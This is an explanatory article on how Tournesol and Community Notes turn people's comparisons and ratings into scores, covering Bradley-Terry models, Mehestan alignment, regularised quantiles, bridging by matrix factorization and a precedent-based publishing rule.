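Under these conditions, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone. The biggest improvement came when the budget was 100,000 units, each comparison used eight units, answers were either-or, and the software had data on which of five groups each item belonged to. The weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 with only ratings or only comparisons, and over 0.9 with both. The proportions hardly mattered as long as each method received at least a tenth of the budget.

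These budgets far exceed what a volunteer would provide. Splitting 100,000 units evenly allows 50,000 ratings, or 500 of each item by the same person, plus 6,250 comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues acknowledge that it seems unrealistic to collect even several independent ratings of one item from one user, and the average Tournesol user has made about 19 comparisons. Mixing ratings and comparisons also worked best with budgets of 500 to 1,500 units, when each comparison used three units and answers were fine-grained, but the largest gains came with bigger budgets.

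Some of the gain may also come from choosing good pairs. In the main experiments, a simulated person who made only comparisons had no first round of ratings to guide the choice of pairs. In a simpler test, comparisons took as much effort as ratings, pairs were chosen at random, and every item counted equally. All three approaches then did about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

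The study had no human participants and assumed how much effort a comparison takes. For long videos, a comparison may take less effort than three ratings, because most of the effort goes into watching. Someone who has just finished a 40-minute lecture can rate it in a second and compare it with last week's lecture in perhaps ten. It would make sense for Tournesol to try asking real contributors to quickly rate every video they watch, then compare the best ones.

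### Considered judgment or taste

A recommender that asks people for their opinions doesn't have to infer their wishes from clicks, but those opinions can still be snap reactions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a recommender meant to serve people's second-order preferences, or what they would like to want, could hardly avoid asking people explicitly what those preferences are.

Hoang and colleagues use the word "volition" for what people would prefer to prefer, as opposed to what they instinctively prefer. They expect many Tournesol contributors to judge videos without thinking through the side effects of promoting them to a large audience, so they don't claim that the platform already collects volitions.

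Tournesol's main question is about what should reach other people, so it doesn't quite measure volition, which is a second-order preference about one's own desires. A doctor might think that everyone should see a video about vaccines without wishing to watch it, or wanting to want to. The wording probably discourages contributors from simply reporting their taste, because it makes them think about an audience, but a fan of physics videos may still sincerely believe that the public needs more physics. The optional criteria may help, since a contributor who has just marked a favourite video as less reliable might think again before recommending it. No published experiment appears to have tested whether Tournesol's wording produces different answers from a plain "which did you prefer?"

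Tournesol's designers hoped to identify the more thoughtful answers after collecting them. The platform recorded how long contributors took to respond and how they moved the slider, for use in what Hoang and colleagues call volition learning. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method for training AI models on people's choices that treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. But to someone looking for volitions, a fast answer could suggest a snap reaction. Either could be true of a given answer, so response time alone is weak evidence of careful thought. Contributors do indicate the strength of their preference directly, using Tournesol's slider.

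### From slider positions to scores

Tournesol's software first calculates separate scores for each contributor, using only that person's comparisons, and later combines the scores of different people.

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise comparisons into numerical scores. In its original form from 1952, each comparison has a winner and a loser, and the probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores:

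P(A beats B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives it about a 73% chance. The software searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable.

The version of this model that Tournesol used in 2021 could not represent a judgment that two videos were equally good, so leaving the slider in the middle had the same effect as not answering. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) solved this with a family of models that accept answers of any strength. The designer specifies only how people would place the slider for two equally good videos, and this determines how the answers should shift as the gap between the scores grows.

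Tournesol makes the simplest assumption, that every slider position is equally likely when two videos are equally good. This is unrealistic, since most people would presumably keep the slider near the middle. But it makes the scoring cautious, because even a strong answer could be noise.

Let r be the slider position divided by 10, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and let g be the gap between the scores of the two videos. The software chooses the scores that minimise this loss:

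loss = (0.02 / 2) × Σ score² + Σ [ln(sinh(g) / g) − r × g]

The first sum covers the contributor's videos and the second covers their comparisons. In the second sum, the term −r × g rewards a large gap in the direction the contributor chose, and the logarithm penalises gaps that are larger than the answer supports. Here, sinh(g) is (e^g − e^−g)/2. If the contributor rates the videos as equally good by putting the slider in the middle, r is 0 and only the penalty remains, so the software moves the two scores closer together.

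The first sum is the prior, the starting assumption that scores near 0 are more plausible than scores far from 0, before any answers come in. Tournesol sets its strength at 0.02, which is weak and corresponds to an expectation that scores vary by about 7 points around 0.

Suppose a contributor makes a single comparison and puts the slider at 5 out of 10 in favour of A. Without the prior, the loss is lowest where

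coth(g) − 1/g = 0.5

which gives a gap of about 1.80. (The function coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, and the left-hand side is the average slider position the model expects for a gap of g.) With the prior, the two scores lie equally far from 0, at g/2 and −g/2, and the condition becomes

0.02 × g/2 + coth(g) − 1/g = 0.5

The gap shrinks to about 1.71, so A scores about 0.86 and B about −0.86. Solving the same equations for other slider positions shows where the prior matters.

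| Slider position in favour of A | Gap without the prior | Gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 4.13 |
| 10 | No finite value | 10.00 |

The prior hardly changes the scores that come from moderate answers, but without it, a single answer at the end of the slider would make the scores infinitely far apart.

The table also shows that the slider brings back part of the problem that led Tournesol to reject star ratings. Moving it from 0 to 2 adds 0.6 points to the gap, while moving it from 8 to 10 adds almost 6. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues compared two contributors who had judged similar videos, one who kept the slider close to the middle and one who often moved it towards the ends. Their scores for the videos would be very different even if they agreed about every video, so the software has to rescale each person's scores before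 combining them.

In a simulation with 500 items, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that adding slider positions made the estimated scores more accurate. They describe Tournesol's 21 positions as a compromise between precision and a manageable number of choices. However, each simulated item had about 100 comparisons, and the simulated answers followed the model perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how precisely a real person who has made 19 comparisons can use 21 positions.

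### How uncertain the scores are

Comparisons among more than two videos form a network. If a contributor has compared A with B and B with C, the software can estimate the gap between A and C. This works only when a chain of comparisons connects the videos. Suppose a contributor compares cooking videos only with other cooking videos, and mathematics videos only with other mathematics videos. The model gives both groups an average score of 0, even if the contributor thinks the worst mathematics video is better than the best cooking video. One comparison between the groups would begin to correct this. When Hoang and colleagues mapped all the comparisons on Tournesol in 2021, they found a dense centre and many videos only weakly connected to the rest.

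Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open how best to estimate the uncertainty of the scores. Tournesol's published code uses a practical measure, moving one video's score up and down while holding the others fixed, until the contributor's comparisons become about 2.7 times less likely under the model. In the example above, A's score could fall by about 2.6 or rise by about 4.5 before reaching those limits. The upper limit is further away because a large gap and a very large one lead to similar answers under the model. At the lower limit, B would be ahead of A by 0.9, so a single answer of 5 out of 10 leaves real doubt about which video the contributor would favour after more comparisons.

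### Why a better judgment never lowers a score

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that if a contributor moves the slider further towards video A in at least one comparison and leaves every other answer unchanged, A's score rises. This isn't obvious when many videos are connected, because the change also affects the other videos' scores, which in turn affect A's. The property is called monotonicity, and some methods of training language models on people's choices lack it.

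The proof is based on how the scores that minimize the loss change when one answer changes slightly. These changes satisfy a set of linear equations in which each video's own term outweighs all the others combined. Indirect effects through other videos can therefore weaken the rise in A's score but never reverse it.

The theorem covers changes to existing answers, but adding a new comparison can lower the winner's score. Suppose a contributor has never compared A and C directly, but their earlier answers put A's score 1.8 points above C's. The model then predicts a slider position of about 5 in favour of A. If the contributor compares the two and chooses only 2 in favour of A, A's score falls. This is reasonable, because A won by less than the model predicted, but it might surprise a contributor who thought any win would help.

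Monotonicity means that a bigger win always gives a higher score, so a contributor who wants to promote A does best by putting the slider at 10, whatever they really think. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one comparison can have only a limited effect on a person's scores, but their worst-case limit grows as the prior gets weaker. With Tournesol's prior, the limit is more than a hundred points, which offers little protection. The main defence against exaggeration has to come later, when the software combines scores from different people.

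### The videos people choose to compare

Comparisons show how videos stand relative to one another, but not whether any of them is good. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the scores the model computes from one person's comparisons always add up to 0. If one person compares twenty superb lectures and another compares twenty scams, the lectures and the scams therefore get the same average score. Asking how strong each preference is doesn't solve this. *ResponseRank* cites a proof by Suppes and Winet that, under certain assumptions, knowing which differences are larger than others determines a person's scores, except for the unit and the zero point.

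The zero point matters on Tournesol because contributors mostly compare videos they already like. An average video in their list is probably much better than an average video on YouTube. But the model would give it a score near 0, the starting score of a video that nobody has judged, so a good lecture could look no better than an unknown video.

The evidence that contributors mainly rate videos they think are worth recommending is plausible but thin. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues counted, for each video, how many others beat it on every criterion. For many videos the count was three or fewer, which they attributed to contributors choosing videos this way. But with ten criteria, even a random collection would contain many videos that no other video beats on all ten.

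Tournesol corrects for selective rating by assuming that 15% of rated videos are worse than a video picked at random. The software shifts the scores so that 15% of them are below 0. For example, if there were twenty rated videos, and the third-lowest score were −2.1 and the fourth-lowest −1.9, adding 2 to every score would leave three below 0. The order and the gaps stay the same, but a typical rated video now has a clearly positive score.

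The 15% figure is a guess about contributors' habits. If they began comparing more bad videos to warn others, the true share might rise to 40%, and many videos worse than a random one would receive positive scores. Tournesol could check the figure by asking some contributors to compare their usual choices with random videos, though volunteers might not enjoy watching the random ones. Adding simple ratings would be easier. In the model of Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, ratings show where a person's opinion turns from unfavourable to favourable. Knowing that point would separate the lectures from the scams, but a demanding viewer's neutral point could still be well above the quality of a random YouTube video.

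## Combining many people's scores: Tournesol's method

Tournesol has to put people's scores on a common scale before it can combine them. Each contributor's scores start out centred on 0, however good or bad the videos were, and their spread depends on how far that person tends to move the slider.

In an invented example, Ana has mostly compared good videos and Ben has mostly compared poor ones. They have two videos in common, the news clip and the explainer.

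| Video | Ana's score | Ben's score | Ana's score after alignment | Ben's score after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle-cure advert | not judged | −4 | not judged | −0.19 |
| News clip | −4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Explainer | −2 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Lecture | 2 | not judged | 1.31 | not judged |
| Documentary | 4 | not judged | 1.69 | not judged |

Before Tournesol aligns their scores, Ben's 4 for the explainer equals Ana's 4 for the documentary, although Ana has judged both and thinks the documentary is far better. Her −4 for a passable news clip also equals Ben's −4 for a fraudulent advert. Ana and Ben don't disagree about anything, but their scales differ in where 0 lies and how large a difference one point represents.

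### Finding a common scale

Tournesol aligns the lists with an adapted version of the Mehestan algorithm. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, designed Mehestan for votes in which each person judges only a small part of a very long list. They prove that no reasonable method can solve the problem by adjusting each person's scores in isolation. If the software stretched every list to run from 0 to 1, for example, Ben's explainer and Ana's documentary would both score 1. To align their lists, the software has to use the videos that both of them have judged.

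For Ana and Ben, the original algorithm works as follows:

1. It stretches each list to run from 0 to 1. Ana's scores become 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and Ben's become 0, 0.5 and 1.
2. It compares the gaps between shared videos. The explainer is 0.25 above the news clip in Ana's list and 0.5 above it in Ben's. Ben's list therefore counts as a vote to multiply Ana's scores by 2, and Ana's as a vote to multiply Ben's by 0.5. Each list also counts as a vote to leave itself unchanged, so the averages are 1.5 for Ana and 0.75 for Ben. The gap is now 0.375 in both lists.
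3. It compares the levels. Ben's scores for the shared videos are now 0.375 higher than Ana's, so the algorithm raises all of Ana's by half of that and lowers all of Ben's by the same amount.

Alignment never changes the order in which a person ranks videos. It also doesn't require people to agree about which of two videos is better, because the second step uses only the size of the gap between the two scores.

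With plain averages, one dishonest person could distort everybody's scale by casting absurd votes in steps 2 and 3. Mehestan therefore finds a cautious middle value among the votes, moves any vote that is too far from it to the maximum allowed distance, and then takes the average. That maximum grows with the number of voters, so a large honest group gets the ordinary average, while the multipliers for two people like Ana and Ben would hardly move from 1.

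Mehestan treats the zero and the unit of each person's scores as arbitrary, a standard assumption in decision theory. A drawback is that if Ben really does care twice as much as Ana about the quality of videos, the algorithm removes the difference as if it were only a habit of expression. But a system that preserved such differences would give more influence to anyone who exaggerated, and comparisons alone can't show whether someone who moves the slider far feels strongly or just tends to use it that way.

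### A hundred reference users

In its original form, Mehestan compares every voter with every other voter on every pair of videos both have scored. In the worst case, according to Allouah and colleagues, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of voters multiplied by the square of the number of items. For the 7,000 contributors and 27,000 videos that Tournesol had in August 2023, that would be about 36 quadrillion steps. The real number would be much smaller because most contributors have few scored videos in common, but Tournesol did all its scoring on what Hoang and colleagues describe as a modest server with four processor cores.

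Tournesol therefore anchors the common scale on a small group of active users with high trust scores. *Pipeline*, Tournesol's software documentation, describes a group of at most 100 people who meet a minimum level of activity. The software aligns these reference users with one another, then aligns everyone else with them. This also makes it easier to compare casual contributors, who often have no videos in common. Someone who has judged a few popular videos has probably judged some of the same ones as a person who has judged hundreds. New or untrusted accounts cannot affect how the software scales other people's scores.

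The shortcut may weaken the guarantee against manipulation. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods relying on a reference set usually cannot limit each voter's effect, because the results can jump when the set changes. Their warning is mainly about reference items, but they also mention changes of users. On Tournesol, a contributor who becomes active enough to displace the hundredth reference user could shift many people's scales at once. The jump would probably be small if the hundred mostly agree about the distances between videos. These hundred are the platform's heaviest users, and they also decide what counts as a large difference in quality for everyone else.

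After aligning the lists, the software shifts the zero point of the common scale so that about 15% of scores lie below it, to correct for people's habit of comparing videos they like. It then standardises the spread of the scores, using the 0.9 quantile of the deviations. Standardising matters for security because a limit of 0.1 on someone's influence means little unless the scale's unit is fixed.

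### How much one person can move a score

The software now has to combine several aligned scores for a video into one. An average has no defence against extreme votes. If nine people score a video at 1 and a tenth scores it at 1,000,000, the average is about 100,000. The median, or middle score, withstands this attack but has other weaknesses. If no honest contributor has judged a video, a single dishonest one determines its median. If five people score a video at −3 and five at 3, one more vote can move the median to either −3 or 3.

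Allouah and colleagues solve this with a regularised median. For scores x(1), x(2) and so on, it is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − x(n)|

The formula can be pictured as forces acting on the video's score. Each contributor pulls the score towards their own with a force of 1, however far away it is, so someone who scores the video at 1,000,000 pulls no harder than someone who scores it at 2. A spring pulls the score back towards 0 with a force of z/L. The result is the point where the forces balance. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so the spring's force is 10 when the score is 1. One additional contributor adds at most one unit of force, which moves the balance by at most 0.1.

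Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one person, one unit force". When contributors have different voting rights, each person's force equals their voting right. A person with half a vote can move the result by at most 0.05.

Formally, Lipschitz resilience means that removing one voter's judgments changes the score of any item by at most L. F dishonest voters can therefore change a score by at most F × L. If unverified accounts share three votes on a video, they can shift its score by at most 0.3 in this step, however many accounts an attacker creates. The same property could protect privacy, since Allouah and colleagues show how to obtain differential privacy by adding random noise in proportion to L.

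The figure of 0.1 covers only this final step. A contributor can also affect the result by influencing the common scale. In the original algorithm, Allouah and colleagues use L/7 in each operation to keep the combined effect within L. By default, Tournesol uses 0.1 separately for alignment, the zero point, the spread and the final score, so one person's total influence could exceed 0.1.

### Giving more weight to objections

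Tournesol uses a regularised quantile, which generalises the regularised median, with a parameter α set to 0.2. A fifth of the scores lie below the 0.2 quantile, just as half lie below the median. To find this quantile, the software weakens the upward pulls. A contributor who scores the video above its current value pulls it up with a force of α/(1 − α), or 0.25, while one who scores it below pulls it down with a force of 1.

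Suppose ten people with full voting rights score two videos, with no uncertainty in their scores. All ten give video A a score of 1. Five give video B a score of 3, and the other five give it −1. Both videos have an average score of 1.

For video A, ten upward pulls of 0.25 add up to 2.5, and the spring balances them at a score of 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. For video B, five people pull up with a total force of 1.25 and five pull down with a total of 5. The net downward force of 3.75 brings the score to about −0.38. Tournesol would display these scores as about 24 and −35, on a scale from −100 to 100.

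| Rule | A, 10 raters | B, 10 raters | A, 100 raters | B, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regularised median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regularised quantile, upward pulls weaker | 0.25 | −0.38 | 1 | −1 |
| Regularised quantile, downward pulls weaker | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 3 |

The table includes the last row because the September 2024 paper on Solidago seems to swap the two weights in equation 10. With ten raters, video A wins under either version, but with a hundred, the printed version would favour the divisive video by a wide margin. The placement of the weights therefore determines whether Tournesol rewards consensus or the enthusiasm of a minority.

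The evidence on which version Tournesol runs is mixed. The documentation sets the quantile at 0.2 for the final score and 0.15 for the zero point. The zero-point setting leaves 15% of scores below 0, so the software appears to count quantiles from the bottom. This supports the version with the lower quantile, in which upward pulls are weaker.

An announcement from August 2023 fits the lower quantile less well. Jakylla (2023), a user of Lemmy's Tournesol community, reported that the development team now required a displayed score of 20 for a recommendation, and that reaching it would take at least three contributors. Under the lower quantile, three full votes would produce a displayed score of only about 7, and reaching 20 would take nine. If upward pulls had a force of 1, two votes would fall just short of 20 and three would pass it. However, the earlier software may have used a different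 rule, since the announcement came shortly before Solidago took over in September 2023. The lower quantile is the more likely reading, but only checking the code that computes it would confirm this.

If that reading is right, a vote pushes a score down four times as strongly as it pushes one up. When eight people score a video above 0 and two score it below, the forces cancel and the video stays at 0. To get a positive score, a video needs more than 80% of the voting weight to come from people who score it above 0.

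There is a reasonable case for this rule. Tournesol can recommend only a few of its thousands of videos, so passing over a good one does little harm compared with what may result from promoting a harmful one to a large audience. An objector may also have noticed an error that the others missed. But a fifth of the voting weight can block a video even if the objectors simply dislike its conclusion, so an accurate documentary on a divisive subject may stay at 0. The rule also does not account for who objects, unlike the matrix-factorization rule of Community Notes, which factors in whether the people who agree on a note usually disagree.

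### Resilience and accuracy

A smaller L protects better against dishonest voters but also reduces the effect of honest ones. With the lower quantile, 4/L people must unanimously score a video at 1 before its collective score reaches 1.

| L | Unanimous full votes needed for a score of 1 | Most that one full vote can lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

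At Tournesol's setting of 0.1, a video with few raters gets a score that mostly reflects how many people support it. If four people score one video at 0.5 and four others score another video at 5, both videos receive a collective score of 0.1, because the spring stops the collective score well below what either group gave. The average Tournesol video probably has only three or four raters, so this must be common. It may still be right for a platform that anyone can join, because four enthusiastic accounts could all belong to the video's creator.

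Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan can combine this protection with accuracy, but only under demanding conditions. Everyone must have the same underlying preferences, and every two voters must share at least two videos that each of them scored differently. Each video also needs more than this number of raters:

(8/L) × (largest gap between two videos / smallest gap that is not zero)²

In the example of Ana and Ben, the largest gap is five times the smallest. With L at 0.1, the proof requires more than 80 × 25 = 2,000 raters for each of their five videos. Far fewer may be enough, but the average video on Tournesol has nowhere near 2,000. Allouah and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could avoid the trade-off. They suspect that no Lipschitz-resilient algorithm can give the stronger guarantee that the result follows a preference shared by a majority, not just one shared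 by everyone.

Simulations suggest that the method works with far fewer people than the theorem requires. Allouah and colleagues created 150 artificial voters and 300 items with known true scores. They gave each voter a random scale and zero point, had each voter score a random subset of the items, and measured how closely the collective scores correlated with the true ones. To imitate the problem of Ana and Ben, they deleted the scores that half of the voters gave to the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave to the worst fifth. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

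The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 before taking the median also fell short, even when voters judged more of the items. Mehestan recovered the true order well once voters had enough items in common, but when data were very scarce it did worse than the simpler stretching method, because too few voters had judged the same items. This is a concern for Tournesol because its data are sparse. An honest voter in the attack experiments judged about 8% of the items, whereas an average Tournesol user has made about 19 comparisons and so judged at most 38 of 35,000 videos, or about 0.1%. The group of active reference users is a sensible response, but these experiments did not test it.

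Dishonest voters all submitted the same random scores for every item, so if they made up a tenth of the voters, they cast about 58% of the votes. Mehestan withstood this attack much better with L at 0.1 than with no limit on influence, because without the limit the attackers could distort the common scale. The limit reduced accuracy only slightly when all voters were honest, so this is good evidence that a value around 0.1 is worth using against crude attacks. Attackers who concentrated on a few videos and otherwise voted like everyone else would be a harder test.

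Solidago's developers have also tested the whole sequence of steps, from trust scores to final scores, on artificial communities. They used 100 random seeds, each generating a separate set of artificial data, and varied the share of untrustworthy users. This let them examine the same trade-off between resilience and accuracy in a setting closer to Tournesol's, where an attacker's influence also depends on trust and voting rights. The Solidago package includes scripts for rerunning the experiments, so outsiders can check how other settings change the results.

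All these simulations measure success against a true set of scores that honest voters share. Real contributors may disagree about what deserves recommending, in which case there is no true score to recover. Simulations can show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for protection at a given L, but not how many objections should be enough to block a video.

### Who sets the parameters

Tournesol's developers chose α and L. Both values appear among the default settings in the software documentation, and contributors do not seem to have voted on either. According to Jakylla, the developers announced the August 2023 scoring change in the week before it took effect and applied it with the weekly score update. Videos that had scored about 60 fell to about 45, and some that had scored −25 rose to about 0. The ranking stayed much the same, and the top 20 still contained the same videos. But in setting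 the new threshold, the developers decided how much support a video needs before the public should see it, and contributors learned of that decision from an announcement.

This is in tension with the project's own argument, because Hoang and colleagues criticise today's large algorithms for letting private groups or governments choose the parameters unilaterally. Tournesol is more open than those systems, since it publishes its code and the public part of its data. Anyone who dislikes an α of 0.2 can recompute the scores from that data with an α of 0.5 and see what would change, but they cannot make Tournesol adopt the result.

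There are good reasons not to put every parameter to a vote. Few contributors could say what L should be, and people who can see the current ranking may support whichever setting helps their favourite videos. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) look for a principled way to choose an aggregation rule, so that powerful participants cannot change the rules for their own benefit. Their method randomly splits the voters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to each group, and picks the rule whose two rankings disagree least. The idea comes partly from peer review experiments. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two panels assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers.

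Tournesol could use this method to compare values of L, but the result might mislead. With a small L, scores mostly reflect how many supporters each video has, and popular videos would have many supporters in both random groups. The two rankings would then agree closely even if they were poor measures of quality. Berker and colleagues exclude rules designed to favour particular items, but they would not exclude a rule that counts supporters, because it treats all items alike. Someone also has to choose which rules to compare.

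Consistency is an even weaker guide to α, which is a value judgment about how much a minority's objections should count against a majority's approval. Without using any mathematics, Tournesol could ask contributors how many objections from ten viewers of a video should be enough to stop Tournesol from recommending it. Participants in WeBuildAI, the food-donation project, made a comparable decision when they divided voting power among the groups. Tournesol could use the median answer as its α, but someone would still have to decide who may vote and justify using the median to combine the answers.

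## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses an approach known as bridging, which rewards items approved by people who usually disagree, rather than items with the most approvals. Meta's version has the same requirement, according to the company's guide, *Community Notes*. Tournesol's quantile, by contrast, counts objections regardless of who makes them.

Ranking by engagement tends to have the opposite effect. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, point out that divisive content does well because it provokes strong reactions, both positive and negative. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extend bridging from notes to recommenders and public decision-making. Bridging can be done in several ways. Polis, an online consultation tool, sorts participants into opinion groups and promotes statements that all the groups approve.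 Community Notes places each person on a continuous scale rather than in a group.

Twitter's Birdwatch first used a supermajority rule, which recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large enough camp could therefore get any note it liked recommended. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that replaced this rule and still forms the core of Community Notes.

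### The model

The system uses matrix factorization, a method that explains a table of ratings by giving each rater and each item a few hidden numbers. It became famous through a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. In Community Notes, the items are notes, and the software predicts each rating, coded as 1, 0.5 or 0, like this:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

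Here μ is a global average, i(u) is the leniency of rater u, and i(n) is the helpfulness of note n. The last two numbers are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. Raters who judge the same notes alike get similar numbers, and which side gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

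If the raters' numbers are held fixed, scoring a single note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating, minus the global average and the rater's leniency, is plotted against the rater's viewpoint. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height where the rater's viewpoint is zero is the note's helpfulness. Helpfulness is therefore an estimate of how a neutral rater would judge the note, even if no neutral rater has seen it.

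The software chooses all the numbers together to minimise this loss:

loss = Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × Σ (μ² + i(u)² + i(n)²) + 0.03 × Σ (f(u)² + f(n)²)

The second and third terms are penalties that keep the hidden numbers near zero unless the ratings justify larger ones. Statisticians call this regularisation. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can before it attributes any to a note's helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

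Under the core rule, X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the 2022 version, a note with helpfulness of −0.08 or less was labeled "not helpful", and notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

### Two notes and two camps

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, one partisan and one shared. Eighty belong to a large camp with a viewpoint of 0.5, and twenty to a small camp with a viewpoint of −0.5. The global average is 0.2, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. Everyone in the large camp rates the partisan note helpful, and everyone in the small camp rates it not helpful. In each camp, 70% rate the shared note helpful and the rest rate it not helpful.

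For the partisan note, the large camp's ratings are 0.8 above the global average and the small camp's are 0.2 below it. A line through those two points has a height of 0.3 at zero and a slope of 1. For the shared note, both camps' ratings are 0.5 above the average, so the line is flat at 0.5. The sizes of the camps don't affect either line.

The penalties then pull these numbers towards zero. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that, given how X scales the terms of the loss, the penalty on a note's helpfulness carries as much weight as about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness. The results below use that penalty and one a fifth as large on viewpoint.

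| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in the large camp | 100% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings in the small camp | 0% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 80% | 70% |
| Estimated helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Estimated viewpoint | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Published | No | Yes |

A simple vote would have preferred the partisan note.

The unequal penalties matter most when only one side rates a note. If only the large camp rates the partisan note, many lines fit the ratings equally well, and the penalties determine which one the algorithm picks. The note's helpfulness then levels off at about 0.36, below the threshold, no matter how many of the camp's members rate it. With equal penalties, it would level off at 0.64, with a viewpoint of 0.32, and X would publish the note based on one camp's ratings alone.

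This caution also affects good notes. If only 5 of the 100 raters came from the small camp, the shared note's helpfulness would fall to 0.37 and X would not publish it. With so few ratings from the other side, the model attributes part of the note's popularity to its viewpoint. (These calculations hold the raters' numbers fixed, whereas the real software estimates them at the same time.)

### A threshold that also demands volume

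Because of the penalty, whether a note meets the threshold depends on how many ratings it has as well as how favourable they are. If a note has k ratings, its helpfulness is k/(k + 9) times the average amount by which those ratings exceed what the model expects given the raters' leniency and the viewpoints involved.

| Ratings received | Average excess needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
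| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

In the example above, no rating can exceed the global average by more than 0.8, so even a note that everyone finds helpful needs nine ratings. This minimum protects against flukes and against a handful of friends publishing a note together. But Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other core condition, about a third would reach 0.40 if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Of those that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

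Notes from small language communities can be less likely to be published because fewer people rate them. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that Community Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek-script notes, compared with 10.9% overall, but this difference disappeared after they adjusted for the number of ratings.

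Under the formula, a "helpful" rating can also keep a note from being published. Suppose a note has 31 ratings with a total excess of 16. Its helpfulness is 16/40, or exactly 0.40, which is enough for publication. Then a lenient rater, whose predicted rating was 0.7, rates it helpful. The total rises by 0.3 to 16.3, but the divisor rises to 41, so the note's helpfulness drops to 0.398, which is too low. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and on X's Community Notes team, shows that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's helpfulness.

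### Filters and additional models

The software fits the model twice. Between the two rounds, it filters out raters whose judgments often differ from the first round's provisional labels. In the 2022 version, at least 66% of a person's ratings had to match these labels. Only the first five ratings on each note counted toward this figure, and only if people made them within 48 hours, so nobody could pass by copying a published result. People who also wrote notes had to meet further conditions. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings before the second round.

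Every rater who passes has the same influence on a note's helpfulness score after the model accounts for viewpoints. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes also estimating each rater's quality, so that the system needs fewer ratings and is harder to manipulate.

X has since added other models alongside the core model, including some for particular topics and for groups of raters defined by region or language. The most important recent addition is the Gaussian scorer, introduced on November 10, 2025. It runs after the core model and can publish notes with fewer ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos report that all these models still describe each viewpoint with a single number.

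### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to relax the requirement for many ratings. His rule compares each new note with notes that X has already published. It uses the core model's description of the raters but ignores the model's estimates of a note's helpfulness and viewpoint.

The rule records four quantities for each side of the viewpoint scale: how much support the note received, how much opposition, how many people rated it, and how many of them were far from the centre. That makes eight numbers per note. A note is at least as strong as another if it does no worse on any of the eight. The rule publishes a note when four conditions hold:

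1. The note is at least as strong as five notes that X published earlier.
2. No note that X labelled "not helpful" is at least as strong as it.
3. Its total support reaches a minimum, equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
4. The first three conditions would still hold after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Laprevotte tested this rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670. The two sets share 69,074 notes, which the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. The rule would have left out 22,596 notes that X published and added 35,945 that X did not.

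To judge quality, he used ratings he had kept out of his rule's calculations, from people to whom X had shown notes at random. Of these ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published. The similarity is encouraging, but the figure for all of X's published notes was 90.8%, so the additions would slightly lower the average. About a third of the added notes no longer met the rule's conditions two weeks after their creation, when X fixes a note's status. If the rule waited until then, it would add 22,351 notes with 91.0% "helpful" ratings, but they would be published later.

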